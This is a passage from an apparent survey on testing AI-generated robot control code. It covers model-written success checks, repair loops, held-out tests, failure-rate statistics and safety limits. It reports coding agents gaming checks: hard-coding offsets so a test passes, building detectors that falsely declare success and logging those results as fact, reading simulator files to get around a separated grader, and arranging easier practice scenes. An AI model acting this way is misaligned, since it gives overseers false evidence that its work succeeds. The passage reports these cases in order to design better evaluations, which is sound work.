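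Gemini's score rose by only 2.3 percentage points when it first selected the relevant part of the image and then judged only that part. The change corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best models scored only 0.02 higher than the best single model.

Camera images, like traces, can't always distinguish success from failure. If the robot's fingers hide the bottle, a firm grip and a near miss can look the same. A sensor that measures the gap between the fingers would usually distinguish them. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but the tested models received only images.

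### Criteria written by the program's own author

A new instruction has no ready-made success check, and the model that wrote the program often writes the check too. A model that mistakes positions measured from the camera for positions measured from the robot's base would write a launch test that expects the first arm target to be (0.05, 0.35, 0.95). The faulty bottle program would pass this test, and a corrected version would fail it.

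*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case from software that calculates stresses in materials. The model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same misinterpretation in both its code and the expected results of its tests. The tests passed, but the code failed four of the five benchmark checks.

Li and colleagues describe a worse case in robotics, in which a coding agent had to build its own detector for whether an object was in place and adjusted it using 16 simulated episodes. The detector then reported 699 successes, of which 91% were wrong. Each report also ended the attempt, so a false one stopped the robot before it had finished the task.

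Criteria written by people are not reliable either. According to Li and colleagues, Chu and colleagues examined 413 failed episodes of one strong agent on three benchmarks and traced 98 of them, almost a quarter, to errors in the criteria. In 79 episodes the criteria included a condition that the instruction did not mention, and in 19 a check contradicted the instruction.

Model-written tests seem to have much higher error rates, at least in general software. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone. Only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted a correct program written by a person, and the suites rejected between 13% and 84% of wrong programs. Claude Fable 5's suites accepted the correct program most often but rejected the fewest wrong ones, though that comparison uses only seven repositories for Fable 5. A suite can reject a correct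 program merely because it assumes a detail that the specification leaves open.

*Accepted but Wrong* (2026), which studied models repairing code after changes to a software library, found little support for having a different model write the tests. The average error rate was 0.161 when a model's tests were applied to its own repairs and 0.187 when they were applied to another model's. The test writer's ability seemed to matter more. GPT-5.6-luna wrote valid tests for 71 of 73 tasks, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B for only 30. Different models may also misread the same sentence in the same way, and switching models would then help little.

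A separate author may still help if it works from different information. Li and colleagues describe a system in which one model role writes the success check, and the system freezes it before another role writes the robot program. The program must then pass from starting positions its author has not seen, and an independent reviewer examines every episode. This arrangement stops the program's author from adjusting the check to fit the program, a risk that grows when an agent repeatedly repairs its code against one criterion. The arrangement does not address a misreading that both roles share.

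What the model knows about a check's purpose also matters. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for games and software services, along with checks to run while the programs were working. The researchers then changed the environment so that programs began to fail. In four of five domains, the checks written by the coding agent Codex missed 52% to 89% of the failures. A simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7% to 9% in three of the domains.

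When the researchers told Codex that it would be called again only if a check failed, its new checks missed 6% of failures in one game, down from 69%. Checks written by three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100%. The simple rule also works only where the program can observe its own successes. The bottle program would need a sensor or a person to confirm that the user has the bottle.

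## Repairing code against its own tests

In a *repair loop*, a model writes a program, a test runs it, and if the program fails, the model uses the error message or trace to revise it. This repeats until the program passes or the attempts run out, as with Tripathi and colleagues' controllers.

The launch test for the bottle program could drive a loop like this. After the first failure, the model would learn that `target.x` was 0.05 and should have been 0.90. It might respond by converting the camera's coordinates properly, or it might add this line:

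```python
x, y, z = x + 0.85, y - 0.40, z - 0.05
```

These offsets give the right answer for the one bottle position in the test, so the program passes. If the bottle is 10 centimetres further away, the hand should go 10 centimetres further forward, but it goes 10 centimetres too high. The test was good evidence about the first version of the program but is weaker evidence about this one, because the model used the expected answer to write it.

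### How retries weaken a pass

Even a model that never sees the expected answers can get a faulty program accepted by trying often enough. If each faulty candidate independently has a 5% chance of meeting the pass criterion, the chance that at least one of *n* faulty candidates passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one candidate, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. The loop stops at the first pass, so whoever receives the program may see only the passing result and not the failures before it.

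In practice some candidates are correct, but a program that passes in a late round is still more likely to be faulty than one that passes early. Suppose the model writes a correct program half the time on 50 tasks and never on another 50. The criterion accepts every correct program and 5% of the faulty ones. About 29 programs pass in the first round, and 13% of them are faulty. By the fifth round most of the solvable tasks have left the loop, and 62% of the programs that pass in that round are faulty.

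In practice, candidate repairs are not independent. If they all share a fault that the test catches, none will pass. A model that reads the failure messages may also do better than chance at producing code that passes the test without being correct. Li and colleagues found no study that measures how many changes accepted by a whole repair loop later fail an independent check.

The false-accept rate can also change as the program improves. The same survey describes an experiment with a simulated arm that sometimes failed by leaving an object hovering over a tray. Tuning the controller raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. A vision-language model accepted 31.1% of the hovering failures before the tuning and 50.0% afterward. There were far fewer hovering failures after the tuning, but in a larger share of them the object hung below the tray's rim, where the model had trouble seeing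 the gap.

The repair loop also stops when a program passes its tests but still has a second fault. Dan gave agents 50 navigation programs with two faults each. In one program, the robot steered back towards its route too weakly and no longer slowed down for turns. An agent using Claude Opus produced 49 repairs that passed verification, but 32 of them still contained a fault.

### What feedback adds to another attempt

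A model that writes a passing program on its third attempt may have benefited from the feedback or just from the two extra attempts. Aphale and Singh (2026) separated these effects in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*. They collected 252 programs written by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, that had failed to lift or stack cubes with a simulated arm. The model then had up to five retries per program, and the simulator restored the original scene for each retry.

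In the main condition, software sorted each failure into one of 14 types and looked up a short written instruction for that type, such as to call `lift` after the grasp. The model wrote a new program from this instruction without seeing the old one. The other conditions changed what the model received:

| What the model received for a retry | Failures recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| The task and the documentation only (*resampling*) | 68.3% |
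| Instructions matched to the type of failure | 85.3% |
| Instructions for a different type of failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed set of instructions per task | 86.1% |
| The failed program to edit, with matched instructions | 21.4% |

The instructions clearly helped, but matching them to the failure didn't detectably improve results. The uncertainty range for matched instructions compared with mismatched ones runs from 6.3 points worse to 4.8 points better, so a small benefit is possible. The instructions seem to have worked as general advice on handling cubes, which the model could have been given from the start. On 700 new scenes, a prompt with the fixed instructions raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although its wording also differed in other ways.

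Such advice can also be wrong for the task. One instruction was to grasp objects at the centre, but a nut-insertion task required a grip on the rim. On that task, matched instructions recovered 82.5% of failures, while resampling recovered 97.5%.

The poor result for editing is harder to interpret because that prompt also asked for a revision instead of a new program. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar result for small models on ordinary code. Showing a model its own failed program with uninformative feedback lowered the pass rate by 6 to 7 percentage points at the two smaller model sizes, compared with starting over.

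These results may not carry over to stronger models or to other kinds of failure. When Aphale and Singh tried a 32-billion-parameter model on stacking, it recovered 52 of 55 failures with or without the instructions. In Zhao and colleagues' ROS translation tasks, many faults show up only once the nodes run and exchange messages. An error message that names a missing package gives the model a fact about the system that it may not find by guessing again.

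*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared giving coding agents one long session with giving them several short ones, using 105 cluttered tabletop tasks in simulation. Each agent had either two hours or three fresh 40-minute attempts, with only the best attempt counted. Kimi K3 succeeded in 30.1% of test episodes after the long session and 6.4% after the short attempts, mainly because it seldom submitted a program within 40 minutes. Claude Opus 5 gained less from the long session (61.9% against 57.1%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better with the short attempts (48.5% against 46.9%). GPT-5.6 Sol typically had its first success after 21 minutes, so 40 minutes was long enough for it.

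### When the agent also builds the success check

SEAR also describes the home-made detector that declared 699 successes, 91% of them false. In that experiment, Claude Opus 5 practised in simulated scenes without a task instruction or an outside grader. Only three of the episodes it used to calibrate the detector were failures, and nothing had moved in any of them. A detector could have separated these failures from the successes by checking only for movement, which is weak evidence that an object is in the right place.

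Declaring success ended an attempt, so 637 episodes stopped without another grasp. The agent then recorded the detector's result as fact in its notes, and later sessions relied on it. The run finished with a 4.6% success rate, while two other runs with the same setup reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Such runs often differ a lot, so the detector may not explain the whole difference.

Models sometimes write better checks. In *SEES* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote success checks for 18 simulated kitchen tasks, and a comparison with the official checks on 900 episodes supported their accuracy. The checks could read exact object states through documented simulator functions, which a real robot lacks. Each check had to hold for three simulation steps in a row to count as a success.

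In ordinary software, too, an agent's own tests can be poor evidence that its code works. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents add features to programs in stages and graded each stage with hidden tests. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time. In comparable stages where the agent's own tests had failed, it still passed 47.9% of the time, so the agent's tests hardly separated good code from bad. Among stages that followed a failed stage and ended with the agent's own tests passing, 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

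### Held-out tests

A *held-out test* uses cases and results that were not available to the model while it was writing or repairing the program. A second bottle position would expose the invented offsets in the bottle program. But new positions do not correct a bad criterion, so Tuzikov's counterfeit patches, which hid a fault without repairing it, could pass from any number of starting positions.

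SEAR divides the starting states of each task into three groups. On LIBERO, a set of household tasks, the agent may use states 0 to 29 freely. A separate grader runs the agent's programs on states 30 to 39 and reports the results during development. States 40 to 49 are for a single test at the end. Developers need the middle group to choose between versions, but each choice fits the program a little more closely to those states.

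In *RoboBridge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to test a revision before keeping it. Their system revises the written procedures that guide an agent operating the robot, rather than a program. For each task, the system drafts a revision using episodes from one set of seeds, and replaces the current procedure only if the revision does better on five other seeds. The final test uses ten more seeds. When the researchers removed the check on the five seeds and kept every revision, success fell from 83% to 69% on one group of tasks and from 94% to 63% on another, with 100 test episodes per figure.

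The number of cases behind each decision matters as well. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scale and Selection*, had one agent revise the prompts, tools and control rules of another that operated a simulated arm. When they accepted every revision, success on the training cases fell from 42% to 34% within ten rounds. They then kept a revision only if it beat the current version on the same fixed cases, and ran 30 rounds with different numbers of cases:

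| Cases per round | Training success, start to end | Success on separate tasks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% to 40% | 47% |
| 10 | 30% to 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 40% to 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 41% to 60% | 67% |

The original code scored 51% on the separate tasks. Repairing it against five training cases doubled its score on those cases, but the final version scored slightly below 51% on the separate tasks. With only five cases, one lucky episode raises the training score by 20 percentage points, which is enough to get a useless revision accepted.

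### A stricter rule for accepting changes

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSkill*, ran into the same problem with robot programs. Claude Code revised programs for ten simulated two-armed tasks, such as packing a box, using eight similar layouts per task for development. Revisions repeatedly did better on those eight and no better, or worse, on others. The researchers therefore tightened the rule for tasks where this happened:

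- A revision must succeed more often than the current program on a set of test layouts, and do no worse on another set that varies the starting conditions. The agents that write the revisions cannot see the records from the test layouts.
- If the current program already succeeds on every test layout, the revision must do better on the second set.
- If two versions differ by four successes or fewer in 64 episodes, both run at least twice more on the layouts where their results disagreed, and the totals decide.

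Once somebody has inspected a task's failures on the test layouts, selection moves to a fresh set.

Rejecting revisions seems to be necessary even with a strong model. Of 317 revisions with enough episodes for a comparison, only 150 raised the success rate. Tests of the whole task were also needed, because the programs' own checks on each step missed many failures. In late versions of the tool-storage task, 24 of the 26 remaining failures had passed all of those checks.

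The retained programs averaged 83.6% across the ten tasks, but this figure includes episodes that Sun and colleagues had used to choose the programs, so they describe it as a measure of performance during development. A final check would need layouts not used to revise or select the programs.

### Old successes and separate graders

A repair can also break something that used to work. *Regression tests* rerun cases that an earlier version passed, and they have to include more than the cases that prompted the change. Li and colleagues describe a revision that extended a routine for putting things in a microwave to every appliance. The revision passed its comparison with the old version, but in the next full evaluation the code lost 79 successes on tasks that involved placing an object on a stove. Undoing the revision restored them. Another system limits how many old successes each task may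 lose. It rejected a revision that raised completions from 7 to 11 out of 50, because one task lost two successes.

The agent should also be unable to change the test or decide its result. SEAR runs each agent in its own container and passes only the frozen program to a grader in a separate container. The grader holds the starting states for the final test and ignores any success that the program reports. Agents still found ways around this separation, mostly by reading simulator files that would not exist on a physical robot. Wang and colleagues concluded that developers have to test this kind of separation by trying to get around it.

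In *Skill2Real* (2026), one model proposes changes to the stored skills and another accepts or rejects them based on evidence from later episodes. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) never relies on the coding agent's report. It also runs each new skill on up to three other demonstrations in which the object is at least 5 centimetres away, and rejects the skill if it reproduces none of them. This would catch a program that only replays one recorded motion.

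A separate reviewer does not make up for running very few trials. In an example from *RoboRSI* (2026), a reviewing model rejected the first version of a skill from its code alone, and the revised version went into use after succeeding in two of three simulated trials. A skill that works only half the time would have a 50% chance of passing that test.

On a physical robot, the agent may influence the test by arranging the scene. SEAR's agents practised five tasks on a real two-armed robot and reset the objects themselves between attempts. For most tasks, practice ended after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached ten in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten scenes set up by a human operator. Two succeeded in four.

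The scenes that the agents set up were easier than the operator's. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into position, only 10 of Claude Opus 5's 64 practice attempts began with the block turned more than 90 degrees from its target, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the starting states for evaluation independently of the agent's resets. They also advise against ending practice because of a streak of successes on scenes that the agent arranged.

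## How many test runs support a claim about failure rates

SEAR's agents mostly stopped practising a task after ten successes in a row. Even if nobody had made the scenes easier, a program that fails a quarter of the time could succeed in all ten runs.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a program fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, so one result doesn't change the chances of the next. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

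(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The "95%" means that, whatever the true failure rate, a bound calculated this way falls below it at most 5% of the time.

Published studies use very different numbers of runs. Li and colleagues note that Embodied First Exam, a large benchmark for coding agents, runs each test once, and that CodeActionBench runs each task three times in one fixed scene. Sun and colleagues ran each of eight tasks ten times on a physical robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a stricter Toyota Research Institute (TRI) protocol of 50 runs per task and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation.

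| Runs | Example | Upper bound on the failure rate if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embodied First Exam | 95% |
| 3 | CodeActionBench | 63% |
| 10 | Sun and colleagues, physical robot | 26% |
| 50 | TRI protocol, hardware | 5.8% |
| 100 | CaP-Bench, simulation | 3.0% |
| 200 | TRI protocol, simulation | 1.5% |
| 300 | | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | | 0.01% |

If a robot fetches 100 bottles a day, 300 test runs without a failure are still compatible with about one failure a day. It would take 30,000 such runs to lower that figure to about one failure every 100 days. Li and colleagues report that AutoEval, a largely automatic test station for real robots, ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours. At that pace, 30,000 runs would take about 35 days, and any change to the program would restart the count.

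Two of Sun and colleagues' programs succeeded in every simulated episode, 37 out of 37 and 27 out of 27. The formula gives upper bounds of 7.8% and 10.5% on their failure rates, but the true rates could easily be higher because the researchers used some of those episodes to select the programs.

Published bounds may also use a different convention. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, while the formula above gives 86.1%. The lower figure comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula.

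### Records with failures

On the physical robot, Sun and colleagues' programs succeeded in 62 of 80 trials, so 22.5% of the trials failed. A record like this needs an interval with two ends. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which for an observed success rate p̂ in n trials is:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p̂ = 0.775 and n = 80, this becomes (0.799 ± 0.095) / 1.048, or a success rate between 67% and 85%. The failure rate is therefore between 15% and 33%. A simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works about as well here, but it gives an interval of zero width when no runs fail.

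*CORE-RL* (2026) instead uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. It is usually a little wider, but it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any number of trials.

The 80 trials cover eight tasks, so the interval applies to that mix of tasks. Sweeping a block into a dustpan succeeded in 4 of 10 trials (Wilson interval 17% to 69%), and putting an apple in a bowl succeeded in 9 of 10 (60% to 98%). These intervals overlap, even though the second task's observed success rate is more than twice the first's.

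Comparing two programs takes even more runs. *Physical AI* calculates that an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials of each program. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one controller succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. That left an 11% probability that the second was actually better, assuming all success rates were equally likely beforehand.

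### What counts as another run

"We ran it 300 times" can describe at least three experiments:

| What the tester repeats | What stays the same | What the failure rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the program | The instruction and the model | How often the model writes a program that fails |
| Running one program from one starting state | The program and the scene | How much chance affects that one case |
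| Running one program in new scenes | The program | How often that program fails across those scenes |

Someone who wants to use one particular bottle program needs the third experiment. *LLMs as MDP Designers* generates and trains a new controller for each of its ten trials, so its success rates measure the generating method, not any one controller. If a tester generates ten programs and runs each 30 times, the 300 runs cover only ten samples of the model's code.

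Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, compared two procedures for improving the written instructions of a language model that operated a simulated arm. They ran each procedure three times and scored each resulting set of instructions out of 99 episodes. The new procedure scored 79, 84 and 66, and the old one scored 42, 82 and 42, so a comparison based on one run of each could have favored the old procedure.

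The totals of 229 and 166 out of 297 are weak evidence that the first procedure is better, because each procedure ran only three times. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, and three of them favour the first group by at least this much. If the procedures were equally good, a gap this large in favour of the first would therefore occur by chance 15% of the time.

### Why simulated runs may be neither independent nor repeatable

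Running the same program 300 times from one seed in a deterministic simulator produces the same result 300 times. Ten runs from each of 30 starting states likewise give only 30 separate results. If all 30 are successes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 separate successes would give. *CORE-RL* therefore resets its simulator to a new random state before each episode.

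Many simulations don't repeat exactly, though. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, tested neural networks that controlled a simulated arm, and reran one set of 100 episodes with the same seeds, so that each episode started the same way as before. The total number of successes was the same, but 11 successes had become failures and 11 failures had become successes.

Rounding is one possible cause of variation between repeated runs. A processor that does many calculations in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change how the result is rounded, and contact between objects can turn that tiny difference into a missed grasp. Generated programs might vary less than neural networks, but the primitives these programs call often use neural networks to detect objects.

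In Yang and Xu's tests, a language model chose the actions during each episode, which adds variation. Three identical repeats succeeded on 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, but the outcome changed between repeats on 20 tasks. Individual results can therefore vary a lot by chance even when the total is stable. Someone who replays a failed seed to find the fault may see the program succeed, so the original execution trace is worth keeping.

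Software faults can also change which cases a test contains. Li and colleagues describe an evaluation in which four parallel episodes should have started from states 4, 5, 6 and 7 but started from 20, 5, 22 and 7. Because of such a fault, two programs meant to be tested on the same scenes could face different ones. Testers can catch this by recording the starting state that each episode actually received.

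The results of physical trials can also depend on shared conditions, such as the operator or the arrangement of the room. In another example from Li and colleagues, a controller succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After people reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight trials from the same starting conditions. More trials on the first day would have narrowed the interval without revealing this problem.

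### Stopping when the result looks good

The formula for a clean record assumes that someone chose the number of runs in advance. If an agent instead practises until it has ten successes in a row, the stopping rule guarantees that the last ten runs are all successes. A program that fails one run in five would eventually reach such a streak, after about 42 runs on average.

An early version of the experiments in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) let coding agents stop after two perfect batches of training episodes. One run stopped with a program that succeeded only 70% of the time on held-out cases.

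The same problem affects comparisons between an old version and a new one. A common method is to run both versions on the same cases and apply McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, each should succeed in about half of those cases. At the usual 5% significance level, a single test of equally good versions wrongly finds a difference about 5% of the time.

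Yu simulated checking the test after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200, and adopting the new version as soon as the test favoured it. In 200,000 simulated comparisons between equally good versions, the new one was adopted 16.1% of the time. This is about three times the intended 5% because each check gives the new version another chance to pass by luck.

One solution is to choose the tasks, seeds, statistic and significance level before running a test and calculate the result once at the end, as *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) did. An earlier test with eight seeds per task had mostly measured noise, so the paper's new test used 48. The revised agent completed 45.2% of its episodes, compared with 41.6% for the original. The analysis compared averages for each task, because treating every episode as independent would have exaggerated the evidence.

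*Sequential tests* let the tester check the results repeatedly as they come in. One kind works like a series of bets. The tester starts with 1 unit of money and, before each disagreement between the two versions, bets half the current total that the new version will win. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the versions are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every episode and adopt the new version if the total reaches 20, as it would after eight straight wins at the start.

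Yu's betting test, which chooses its bets differently, wrongly adopted the new version 0.3% of the time. When the new version was better by 8 percentage points, the test detected the improvement 61% of the time. A second sequential method wrongly adopted the new version 0.7% of the time and detected the improvement 86% of the time, after an average of 700 episodes.

These guarantees depend on testing both versions under the same conditions. When Yu gave each version its own random disturbances, the betting test's false-adoption rate rose to between 11.8% and 50.5%. A test that stops early also needs a different kind of interval, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends a *confidence sequence*, which remains valid however often someone checks the results.

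Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of runs needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison that needed 80 trials with pass/fail results but only 18 with a continuous progress score. The score has to measure progress that matters, though, and a robot that often gets halfway through delivering a bottle may never finish.

Picking the best of many results creates a similar bias. One network in Yu's experiments was recorded as the best after it succeeded in 63% of 100 episodes, but over 1,200 episodes it succeeded in 56.5%. Yu calculated that the best of 27 such results would be 9.8 percentage points too high on average.

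### Searching for failures

Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare failures. If one starting state in 10,000 leads to a collision, 300 random runs will miss it 97% of the time. A search can instead look for the conditions closest to failure by using the robustness margin, which measures by how much a trace met or broke a requirement.

For the bottle program, the requirement might be to stay more than 0.3 metres from obstacles. The search would then go like this:

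1. The tester sets the ranges to explore, such as where the chair, the bottle and the user can be.
2. The simulator runs a few random cases and calculates the margin of each.
3. An optimiser proposes new cases, often close to those with the smallest margins.
4. The simulator runs these, and the process repeats until a margin is negative or the time runs out.

Suppose moving the chair towards the robot's route reduces the margin from 0.25 metres to 0.11, then to 0.03 and finally to −0.02. In the last run, the robot comes within 0.28 metres of an obstacle. The earlier runs all pass, but the search uses their shrinking margins to find the failure.

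This guidance works only if the margin changes gradually. For example, moving a visible bottle around the table may give no hint of the crash that occurs when the bottle is missing. A search can also settle on one awkward chair position and miss a worse one elsewhere.

One failure disproves the claim that the program always meets the requirement, provided that the case is within the allowed conditions and the simulator and pass criterion are correct. This holds even if the case was found by an optimiser searching for failures. A failure in simulation may not occur on hardware, however. Li and colleagues report that people who searched for unsafe behaviour inside a learned video simulator later reproduced some of it on a real robot.

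A search for failures can't establish a failure rate, even if it finds none. The 3/n bound assumes independent runs drawn from the conditions in which the robot will work, but a search uses earlier results to select each case, so all 300 runs might test situations around one chair. For the same reason, 40 failures in 100 search runs do not mean the failure rate is 40%. To estimate the rate, the tester has to draw new cases at random from the robot's working conditions.

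### Choosing which generated settings to test

*Learning to Probe LLM-Guided Controllers for Hallucinations via Conformally Regularized Prompt Sampling* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, November 2026) presents CERES, a method that instead chooses its tests to learn to predict how well a controller will perform. The language model supplies seven numbers to an existing controller rather than writing a program. These numbers set how much weight the controller gives to reaching the target, staying within bounds, saving effort and moving smoothly. The controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step, then repeats.

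Seven valid numbers can still produce poor behaviour, and checking for this requires a complete run. CERES therefore predicts a performance score between 0 and 1 from the text of the prompt. When choosing the next prompt to test, it favours prompts unlike those already tested, but applies a penalty if results for similar prompts have been hard to predict. After the run, it compares the actual score with the prediction and updates the predictor.

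In tests with one robot at a time, CERES reduced the predictor's mean squared error by 9% after 44 runs. Choosing the most dissimilar prompts took 51 runs to achieve the same reduction, and random choice did not achieve it within 400. The predictions were still weak after 400 runs, when the best version explained only 21% of the variation in scores, up from 13% at the start.

The statistical guarantee has two main parts. The first limits how much worse the predictions can be, over the whole series of tests, than those of the best fixed predictor of the same form. The second limits how often the actual score can fall outside the intervals around the predictions. The target was for 80% of intervals to contain the score, and in the experiments between 78.75% and 81% did. The guarantee depends on assumptions, including that each prompt's average score stays constant and that similar prompts have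 similarly variable results.

Neither part bounds a failure rate. The score combines how close the robot gets to its target, how soon it arrives, its effort and its smoothness, with no separate term for safety. If the four count equally, a robot that never moves gets more than half the available points, because it uses no effort and makes no jerky movements. CERES also uses deliberately chosen prompts, so the share of poor scores among them does not estimate how often the language model supplies bad settings. Estimating that would require a random sample of prompts and a rule for which scores count as failures.

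## Testing for unsafe motion as well as task success

Suppose somebody corrects the coordinates in the bottle program and the grasp now works. The first `go_to_pose` raises the hand diagonally past the front edge of the table to a point above the bottle. The hand moves at a metre per second, and its fingertips pass 4 centimetres from the edge, where someone might be resting an arm. The robot then picks up the bottle and delivers it, so a test that checks only where the bottle ends up passes the run.

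### How often successful robots break safety limits

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with neural networks that turn camera images into motor commands, not with generated programs. They kept the tasks and success checks of two simulated benchmarks and separately scored the recorded motion against up to eight limits, such as those on contact force and on pushing nearby objects.

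On the LIBERO household tasks, 15 of the 18 networks succeeded more than 90% of the time but still broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of their episodes. On the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of the successful episodes broke a limit. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another benchmark for such networks, also found that unsafe successes are common.

Networks that succeeded more often were not necessarily safer. Among five networks tested on the same kitchen episodes, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of episodes that stayed within all limits ranged only from 48.9% to 52.0%.

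The share of episodes counted as unsafe depends heavily on the limits. With a force limit of 200 newtons, about 51% of the kitchen episodes were unsafe. A limit of 500 newtons would lower this to 23%, and a limit of 100 newtons would raise it to 74%. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, all of the networks' successful attempts broke a limit, so the limits may not suit that task.

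Generated programs could have quite different rates, because they usually call a planner that avoids known obstacles. But the same kinds of success check apply to them.

### Generated code for drones

Tang, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*, tested generated code for drones. They covered four kinds of harm: injuring people, damaging objects, attacking infrastructure such as transmission towers, and breaking US aviation rules. Their benchmark has over 400 instructions. Some ask for a crash outright, some could cause one by accident ("fly above the car, and land"), some break a rule, and the rest are ordinary flying tasks.

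The resulting programs ran in the AirSim simulator, which recorded collisions. The collision score is:

1 − (cases that ended in a collision) / (all cases that asked for or risked a crash)

| Model | Avoided collision | Followed aviation rules | Code ran without errors | Completed ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.7% | 31.3% | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 32.6% | 43.8% | 99.0% | 81.3% |
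| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 44.5% | 46.9% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.9% | 68.8% | 85.3% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.7% | 65.6% | 96.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.8% | 90.6% | 66.4% | 18.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99.1% | 78.1% | 90.2% | 56.3% |

These models are now old. Tang and colleagues conclude that models trade safety against usefulness, but the formula produces part of that pattern because it counts refusals and programs that crash before take-off as avoided collisions. Llama 2 completed fewer than one in five ordinary tasks, so much of its 98.8% collision-avoidance score may come from drones that never flew near an obstacle.

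The trade-off can also change with the prompt. Adding examples of refusals and safe distances to the prompt raised GPT-3.5-turbo's collision score from 13.7% to 95.1%, and the model still completed 93.8% of the ordinary tasks. However, some of the examples closely resembled the test instructions.

The bottle program has a different problem, because its instruction is harmless. In *AeroEval*, Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026) tested drone programs for ordinary missions such as deliveries and farm surveys. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini could revise its programs using feedback only from code checks, which covered syntax, function calls and whether the program matched the request. The delivery drone still flew straight into a building in 8 of 10 runs. In the main experiment, 151 of 293 programs passed the code checks, but only 48 of those also behaved correctly in simulation.

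A language model judged most of these flights by reading a list of positions and a description of the surroundings. Experts labelled 15 flights and rejected 12, three of which the model had accepted. Ordinary software can calculate the distance between a drone and a building, so this part of the judgement does not need a language model.

### Turning a limit into a requirement

A testable limit needs a quantity that the execution trace records, a threshold, and a rule for when the limit applies. For the bottle program, the requirements could be these:

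| Limit | Requirement | What the trace must record |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The arm always stays more than 5 cm from the table, except during the grasp | The position and shape of the table and every part of the arm |
| Speed | No part of the arm exceeds 0.25 m/s while a person is within 1 m | Positions, times and the distance to each person |
| Force | No contact force ever exceeds 200 N | The force at each contact |
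| Workspace | The hand always stays inside a box in front of the robot | The position of the hand |
| Distance to people | The hand stays at least 0.5 m from everyone until the handover | The positions of the hand and of each person |

The numbers are invented, except for the 200 newtons, which Fan and colleagues based on a technical specification for robots that work beside people. They use it as a rough proxy in simulation, not as a certified safety limit.

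The swing past the table edge breaks the collision requirement, with a robustness margin of 4 − 5 = −1 centimetre. If someone is sitting at the table, it also breaks the speed requirement, with a margin of 0.25 − 1.0 = −0.75 metres per second. In an empty room, the same program meets the speed requirement because the condition about a person never applies. The starting states therefore have to include people. Fan and colleagues used scenes without people, so their results do not cover this kind of danger.

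Limits need exceptions because some tasks require the motion that a limit forbids. A correct grasp could fail the collision requirement without its exception, because the fingers have to go near the table. Fan and colleagues limit the tilt of a held object to 15 degrees, except when the task is to put a bottle in a wine rack. Their exception covers the whole episode, so it would also allow the robot to tilt the bottle on the way to the rack.

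Checking a force limit requires frequent sampling, because the typical force violation on LIBERO lasted only one control step, or 0.05 seconds. The simulator's force values are only approximate for impacts this short.

Fan and colleagues compare violations measured in different units by dividing the amount over each limit by a fixed scale and capping the result at 1. For contact force, the limit and the scale are both 200 newtons, so a 201-newton contact scores 0.005 and a 500-newton contact scores 1.

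### RoboCritics: checking the recorded motion

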